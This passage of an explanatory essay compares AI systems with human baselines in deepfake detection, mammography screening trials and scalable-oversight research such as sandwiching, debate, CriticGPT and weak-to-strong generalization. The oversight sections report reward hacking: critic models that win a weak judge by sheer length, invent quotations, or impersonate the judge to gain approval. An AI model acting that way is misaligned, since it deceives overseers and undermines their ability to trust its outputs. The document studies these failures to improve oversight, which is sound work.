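| Generator | Fakes people flagged | GenD-PE (AUC) | PwTF-DVD (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 0.665 | 0.345 |
| Wan 2.6, from text | 75.2% | 0.883 | 0.716 |
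| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 0.766 | 0.267 |
| Wan 2.2, from a frame | 33.6% | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| LTX 2.3, from a frame | 25.2% | 0.815 | 0.795 |

People flagged LTX fakes about as often as they flagged real videos, so they probably couldn't tell them apart, although both detectors could. With Grok Imagine, the results were nearly the reverse. PwTF-DVD's AUC of 0.345 means that it usually rated a real video as more suspicious than a Grok fake. The table includes only 107 to 132 human answers per generator, but the gaps are much too large to be noise. Unlike in the student video study, people and detectors here each have information that the other lacks.

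All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection released in 2019. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on a small set of clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on different kinds of scene. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo 3.1, though its training data included neither generator. These scores would easily beat the volunteers' on both. But its AUC on frame-based LTX fakes fell from 0.865 to 0.670, and retraining on LTX clips instead lowered its average AUC across all generators. Retraining can therefore reverse the ranking of people and software in either direction, and it is hard to predict which generators' fakes will become easier to detect.

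### Choosing a checker today

A newsroom choosing between its staff and its software to check a suspicious clip may not need a ranking that lasts, since it can test both again when the fakes change. Such comparisons are worth running, provided the newsroom tests its own staff and its own tool on recent fakes and at the same false positive rate. An average over 95 academic detectors or 2,000 undergraduates is a poor substitute. The newsroom also usually won't know which generator made the clip, so it can't look up whether people or software did better on fakes from Grok or LTX.

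A detector could also outperform the newsroom's staff at checking suspicious clips and at screening a feed, yet still be too unreliable for either task. Suppose the staff perform like the DF26 volunteers. If half the suspicious clips they check are fake, about 69% of the clips they flag would be fake, and so would 38% of the clips they pass. If they screened a feed in which 1% of videos were fake, only about 2% of the clips they flagged would be fake.

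## What do radiology trials show?

Unlike a newsroom checking a suspicious clip, breast screening programmes have a settled human process to compare software with and a way to learn later what that process missed. In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German procedure in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist. The woman comes back for more tests only if the scan still seems suspicious after that discussion. An evaluator can therefore compare a tool with what clinics do instead of with an "average radiologist".

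The later evidence comes from interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some were missed at screening without anyone noticing, while others grew after the scan or didn't show up on it. Those others occur regardless of who or what reads the scans, so if two large, randomly assigned groups of women have different rates of interval cancer, the reading method with the higher rate is probably missing more cancers.

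Leaving interval cancers out of the answer key favours the human readers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, compared six studies of AI error rates and found that two counted only screen-detected cancers. With that key, a breast with a cancer the radiologists missed counts as healthy, and if the software flags that cancer, it is scored as a false alarm.

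### From stored scans to real clinics

Tests of a screening tool usually start with stored scans whose outcomes are known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a test of Google's mammography tool on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The tool caught 54.1% of the cancers, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. Both figures look low because the total included cancers found years after the scan. The tool's false positive rate was slightly higher, at 5.7% compared with the reader's 4.8%.

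A test like this can show how accurate the tool is on its own, but not what people will do with its flags. In the same paper, a simulation that used the tool in place of the second reader predicted 17.7% more detected cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then gave people the flags from the same version of the tool. The study covered 45,602 women, and 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Screening detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI as second reader and 7.6 with a human second reader, a difference that was not statistically significant.

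The two studies used different samples, so the shortfall can't be measured exactly, but Warren and colleagues could see that the AI's lead shrank at arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, while two human readers had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% without it.

The arbitrators overruled correct AI flags on 93 women with cancer, which removed most of the AI's benefit. Most of these dismissals were probably reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. They also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women, and for 36 of the 84 cancers with a recorded location, the AI hadn't marked the right place. For many women, the arbitrators could also look at earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't analyse.

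Reader studies show how people respond to a tool, but often under artificial conditions. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four junior radiologists read scans before and after seeing an AI's output. In one arrangement, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9%. But a fifth of the cases were cancers, more than 30 times the share in German screening, and no group reread the scans without the AI. The result is encouraging for inexperienced readers, but it provides little evidence of what a screening programme would gain.

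The remaining step is to change the whole workflow for some patients and not others, then follow both groups. Such a trial includes real workloads, real cancer rates and any trust or distrust the staff develop. Radiologists have already used one tool widely without this kind of evidence. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots. American clinics adopted it on a large scale, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

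### MASAI and the meaning of "no worse"

The strongest workflow trial so far is MASAI, in Sweden. Its main result appears in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a new workflow in which software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

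According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review that covers an earlier analysis of the trial, the new workflow cut the amount of reading by 44.3%. A reduction that large would make the change worthwhile even if the workflow found no additional cancers, provided it didn't miss more than before.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that. In a trial with only 1,000 women per group, each group would be expected to have about two interval cancers, and the test would probably show "no significant difference" even if the software doubled the rate. A non-inferiority test, which Omar and colleagues used for AI judges, avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the new method, which passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin.

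MASAI's margin was 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.20 times the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1.55}{1.76} = 0.88 \qquad (95\%\ \text{interval: } 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18)$$

The upper end of the interval, 1.18, is just below 1.20, so the new workflow passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although these figures make a reduction more likely than not.

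Choosing the margin is a value judgment. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Someone unwilling to accept that increase to save radiologists' time might have set the margin at 10%, and the same data would not have met it.

A margin can also be so wide that passing means little. Warren and colleagues allowed both sensitivity and specificity to fall by five percentage points. Their human arm wrongly recalled 3.5% of healthy women, so a workflow that wrongly recalled nearly 8.5% could in principle have passed. The actual rate with AI was 3.2%, and they suggest considering separate margins in future. Small losses can also add up if each new tool only has to come within a margin of the last one. If three successive tools each missed 15% more cases than the one before, the miss rate would rise by about half.

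In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group, with about 82 interval cancers appearing later, compared with about 262 and 93 in the group without AI. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

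Later screening would presumably have found many of the other 65 or so cancers, though finding them sooner may still help. Some might never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, so interval cancers are the more trustworthy outcome.

The trial supports replacing Swedish double reading with this particular workflow, but not letting the software read alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Because it had no AI-only group, it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's own judgment. It also can't show whether the sorting or the detection support contributed more to the results.

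Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to replacement by using AI in place of one of the two radiologists. According to the same review, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers among 58,344 women, compared with 250 for two radiologists. This is good evidence for replacing the second radiologist, but a person still read every scan.

### PRAIM and the radiologists who switched screens

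PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. It included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software had rated it among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

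Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the comparison group contained more of the difficult scans and more of the cancers. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to comparisons between similar scans, accounting for which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

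The adjustment changed the results a lot:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment accounts for more than half of the reported gain in detection, and for the finding that recalls didn't rise. It is a reasonable adjustment, and several alternative methods gave similar answers. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a comparison in which AI should have made no difference, and they found almost none. But readers have to trust that they accounted for everything that influenced the radiologists' choice of viewer. MASAI doesn't need that assumption because it assigned women at random, so it is stronger evidence even though it included less than a quarter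 as many women.

PRAIM also measured detected cancers rather than interval cancers. Screening with AI found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra detection may be overdiagnosis, and that finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

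They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. Radiologists would still have read all the other scans, so the result doesn't show how the software would do alone. The calculation is also based on scans that radiologists did read, and it can't include cancers that both they and the software missed.

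### Do AI and radiologists miss different cancers?

In PRAIM, radiologists and the software corrected some of each other's mistakes, but the software corrected more. Its safety net showed 2,233 alerts to radiologists who had just judged a scan unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women with accepted alerts turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans the software had tagged as normal.

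How much an extra check finds depends on its threshold. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 scans for an additional human review, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 scans and caught 10 of those 11 cancers. The looser threshold therefore added 449 reviews and ten recalls to find one more cancer.

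van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at what kinds of cancer each side misses. From collections containing 421 cancers, they picked out those on which an AI tool and human readers had disagreed, and had 14 radiologists describe the 26 that were usable. The 15 cancers missed by the AI were small, with a median size of 9 mm. The 11 missed by people had a median of 21 mm, and the radiologists more often rated them as very likely malignant. The paper suggests that people had mostly overlooked their 11, while the AI had more often seen something but scored it too low to flag.

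That would be a useful division of labour, since alerts work well when the problem is that someone overlooked something. But ten of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one hospital in Padua, and a cancer could count as missed by people if a single reader had cleared it. The study also selected only disagreements, which left out the cancers that both sides missed, so nobody can calculate phi from it.

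*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that an AI failed to locate 13 cancerous lesions, 4% of those in the test set. For the typical lesion among these 13, about 63% of human readers were wrong too. AI and radiologists therefore seem to fail on some of the same hard cases, as N-version programs did, but to differ on many of the others.

### Accurate advice that didn't help

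Different errors are useful only if someone can combine the two judgments well, and a large experiment with chest X-rays suggests that radiologists often can't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability that patients had various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

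The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Showing them the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the predictions, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

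Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = d \cdot \log(\text{own odds}) + b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence})$$

An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what the reasoner already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment ($b < d$) and treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

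Giving the AI too little weight is less dangerous than double counting because it only wastes part of the benefit. The radiologist's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes will change for the better.

Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who counts the prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 80%. One who counts it at half weight ($b = 0.5$) multiplies by $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.4, and reaches 62%. If the radiologist treats anyone above 50%, the AI has caused an unnecessary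 treatment even though the radiologist trusted the AI too little.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. This is a form of routing, which means choosing whose judgment to use for each item. Eisemann and colleagues cite a similar result for mammography by Leibig and colleagues, who tested a system on stored scans. The system used the AI's prediction when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to radiologists. It did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

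The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were new to the tool and had learned about it only from instructions, a video and 50 examples. With months of use, they might learn when to trust it. The experiment also tested only one AI model, from 2019, and its main comparison covered only two broad types of finding. Its results are still hard to dismiss, because the participants were professionals who performed about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

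### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

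These numbers probably overstate the harm from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, though they are often quoted as a measure of it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the study didn't measure the effect of a deployed tool. The study also compared radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, which doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

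A more recent experiment used a commercial tool and included that missing comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience, who judged mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, and they looked less closely at the images. On 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

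Experienced readers therefore seem able to dismiss a false alarm but may be reassured when the tool flags nothing. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, is consistent with the first point. False alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' ratings didn't change.

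Neither mammography experiment measures the net effect of a tool, because the researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes. In the eye-tracking study, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. A reader who loses 32 points of sensitivity on those cancers has to gain about 17 points on the others to break even. If the AI had missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of less than four points would be enough. That may be why *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, found that AI support improved accuracy overall.

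### Why the screening workflows may have done better

Several features of the Swedish and German workflows might explain why they did better than the chest X-ray experiment. MASAI's sorting didn't require a radiologist to combine two probabilities. Sending a suspicious scan to two people can help even if both ignore the software's marks. The sorting also concentrates cancers in the pile that gets two readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a pile with more cancers may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing. That could help, because Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common, but readers of the other pile would see even fewer cancers than usual.

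PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so it could catch a missed finding without influencing the initial reading. The software also showed nothing for the roughly 40% of scans where its prediction was uncertain, and Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions were the harmful ones. For most women in the AI group, one of the two readers didn't use the AI viewer and could catch mistakes the other made because of the software. The "normal" tag is the weak point, because radiologists could see it before they read the scan. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 on the others, which is sensible if the tag is right but risky otherwise.

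No trial has varied these features one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown. In the British arbitration study, the arbitrators who removed the AI's false alarms also removed most of the cancers it had caught early, so more human checking is not necessarily better. Researchers could settle part of the question by randomly varying whether readers see the AI's verdict before or after recording their own, and counting the interval cancers in each group.

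## What is the baseline when people cannot check the answers themselves?

Radiologists are competent at reading scans, and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes. People who check AI work may lack both the skill to judge it and any later evidence of their mistakes. A reviewer who can't follow a model's long mathematical arguments can only guess which ones are valid, so matching that reviewer's accuracy is far too low a standard for an oversight tool. A panel of such reviewers couldn't supply an answer key either, because its majority vote would only combine their guesses.

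Scalable oversight researchers have the same problem when they test their methods, because they can't tell whether a method worked if nobody can check the answers. They usually solve this by picking questions that are too hard for the participants but not for everyone.

### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

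1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical participants but less capable than experts.
2. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, with no help from experts.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts judge how well they did.
4. If the results fall short, the researchers change the method and start again. They are looking for a method that works the first time, since there will eventually be no experts to correct it.

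The non-experts' unaided score is the lower baseline. The model's own score is a second comparison, because a human-model team that scores below the model alone would do better to copy the model's answers. The experts' score is the upper reference.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with published answers in place of experts. They used exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words (QuALITY). Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question. On both tasks, they could chat with an AI assistant that was weak by today's standards. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

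| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People with the model therefore beat both lower comparisons but fell short of the experts. The unaided human baseline, however, depended on who counted as a non-expert. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for scoring too well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusions were reasonable because the design needs people who know less than the model. Still, the excluded MMLU participant, working alone, outscored the vote of the other four with the model.

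The participants also had trouble telling when they were wrong. On MMLU, their weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Someone using this method for real oversight would have accepted many wrong answers with high confidence.

Repeating the experiment on exam questions would be hard today. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, checkable tasks. On those tasks, experts can no longer serve as the upper reference.

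### Debate and its rivals

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

Whether debate helps depends on what help the judge would have had without it. Experimenters often measure how well the judge does alone, with only the question and the possible answers. They also test "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. If the questions are about a text the judge can't see, the score of someone who has read it is the upper reference.

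*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about QuALITY stories. The judges never saw the stories, but the debaters could show them short verified quotations. Most of the debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. All the questions had two options.

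| | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging AI | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judging AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

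(Michael and colleagues didn't test the judge alone. The 50% reflects how unsure nearly all their judges were at the start.)

Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. When it was the consultant and argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. Consultancy is harder to beat as a baseline when the consultant lies badly. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI systems made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow just because the baseline gets worse, so studies should report the judge's accuracy in debate as well as the lead.

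Much of the gain over the judge alone may come from the quotations rather than the arguing, because a judge who hasn't read the story also has almost no information to work from. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks. In some, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a less capable model. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate generally beat the judge alone too, but giving the judge the article worked better. Without a hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone, and the weakest judge did better without debate.

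Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard consultancy as a weak baseline because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would usually argue for whatever it thought was right. On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, their strongest model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would have matched that score. When the adviser could choose which answer to argue for, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

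Always deferring to the adviser is a good policy if the adviser is honest, but oversight is mostly meant for cases where it might not be. An evaluator should therefore test both an adviser that chooses its own answer, to see what usually happens, and one that must defend a wrong answer, to see how bad the results can get.

### Did later experiments confirm the gains?

Later work has mostly confirmed that debate beats one-sided advice. Whether it beats a capable judge working alone still depends on the task and the judge.

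Two recent studies used human judges' own earlier answers as the baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used lesser-known facts about science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

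The 16-point gain in the second study is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused this group into guessing, its accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too few for the group's final accuracy of 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. The consultancy group started at about 51%, so guessing wouldn't have raised its accuracy. The experiment is decent evidence that debate loosens false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth.

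AI judges in the same study had mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer form of one-sided advice. A stronger model wrote and defended a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and could agree or disagree. Hidden tests or known solutions determined whether the solution was actually correct.

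Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge gains little by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

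Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but an organisation can test both conditions with little effort before it relies on a critic.

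Some researchers have started using debate itself as the baseline. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another demanding baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge hears a case for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other. The researchers who introduced it found it the strongest of their baselines. Comparing debate with double consultancy shows how much the rebuttals add.

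### AI critics

A critic can also help a person directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers tested it on two sets of bugs: ones that contractors had inserted and documented, and ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already spotted.

Both sets of bugs are biased. Natural bugs that someone has already caught are probably easier than average for people. The inserted bugs are harder for AI because the researchers asked contractors to choose ones that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

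CriticGPT nevertheless caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT, but that their reviewers were representative of the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The reviewers were therefore a suitable baseline for deciding whether to change the training process, but not for claiming that AI reviews code better than people can.

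The critics also made more false complaints than people, including bugs that didn't exist and trivial objections. Longer critiques found more real problems and contained more false ones, so adjusting the length has much the same effect as moving a threshold. In a third arrangement, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments:

| | Serious problems covered | False or trivial complaints |
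|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People using CriticGPT found more problems than people working alone, but their main advantage over CriticGPT alone was that they made fewer false complaints. Someone who compared only people with and without CriticGPT would probably attribute the increase in problems found to the teamwork, even though CriticGPT could have produced the same gain by itself.

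McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic clearly found some real faults, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged and a confident critique may have persuaded some reviewers to mark down good answers.

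False complaints are still a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI help did as well as or better than those with it on most measures. That study was small and used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. Some of the model's suggestions looked reasonable but sent programmers in a fruitless direction, and better models may have the same problem. Such suggestions waste more time than obviously silly ones.

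Training can make the problem worse if it rewards a critic for convincing the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every case by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words largely fixed this. However, when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

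### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy makes it hard to compare methods across tasks, since a gain of five points means more when only six were available. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a measure for this problem, along with experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak score.
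2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the achieved score.
3. Train the same kind of large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{achieved} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered $12/20 = 60\%$ of the gap between the small model and the ceiling. A result of 0% means the large model did no better than the small model, and 100% means the small model's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

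The measure needs a known ceiling because the same 12-point gain could be most of the possible improvement or very little of it. If the ceiling were 95% instead of 80%, the method would have recovered only 34% of the gap. Finding the ceiling requires correct labels, and an organisation that had them wouldn't need a weak supervisor.

The experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues shows how much the lower baseline matters too. They trained a model with rewards from the weak judge and compared the results with and without a critic. For the ceiling, they replaced the judge with a program that compared each final answer with the correct one. The best accuracy was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with the critic added and 77.30% with the answer checker:

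$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

So "45% of the gap" is a gain of about two points. The calculation also uses training without a critic as the lower baseline, whereas the original definition uses the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems itself. From that baseline, training with the critic recovered 76% of the gap, but training without one already recovered 56%. All these figures are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret them.

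The two-point gain also understates the critic's value. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one the model learned to win the judge's approval by writing comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on. An engineer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer.

### From artificial gaps to real ones

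In all these experiments, someone or something could establish the right answer. People who want to oversee systems more capable than any expert have to assume methods that work across these artificial gaps will also work across real ones.

The best reason to think they might is that the gap at any one time could stay small. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who simulated roughly this arrangement, point out that a developer could use each generation of models to judge the next. Checking can also be easier than solving. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of problems could tell right solutions from wrong ones with 76–91% accuracy. Approving everything would have been right only about 60–74% of the time, so the models could indeed check work at the limit of what they could do. The finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate is also encouraging,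 although Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a smaller effect on a wider range of tasks.

However, the judges in many of these experiments were missing information rather than concepts. Those in the QuALITY debates didn't have the story, and most would have become experts on it after half an hour of reading. Someone who lacks the concepts needed to follow an argument can't catch up by reading a few quotations from it.

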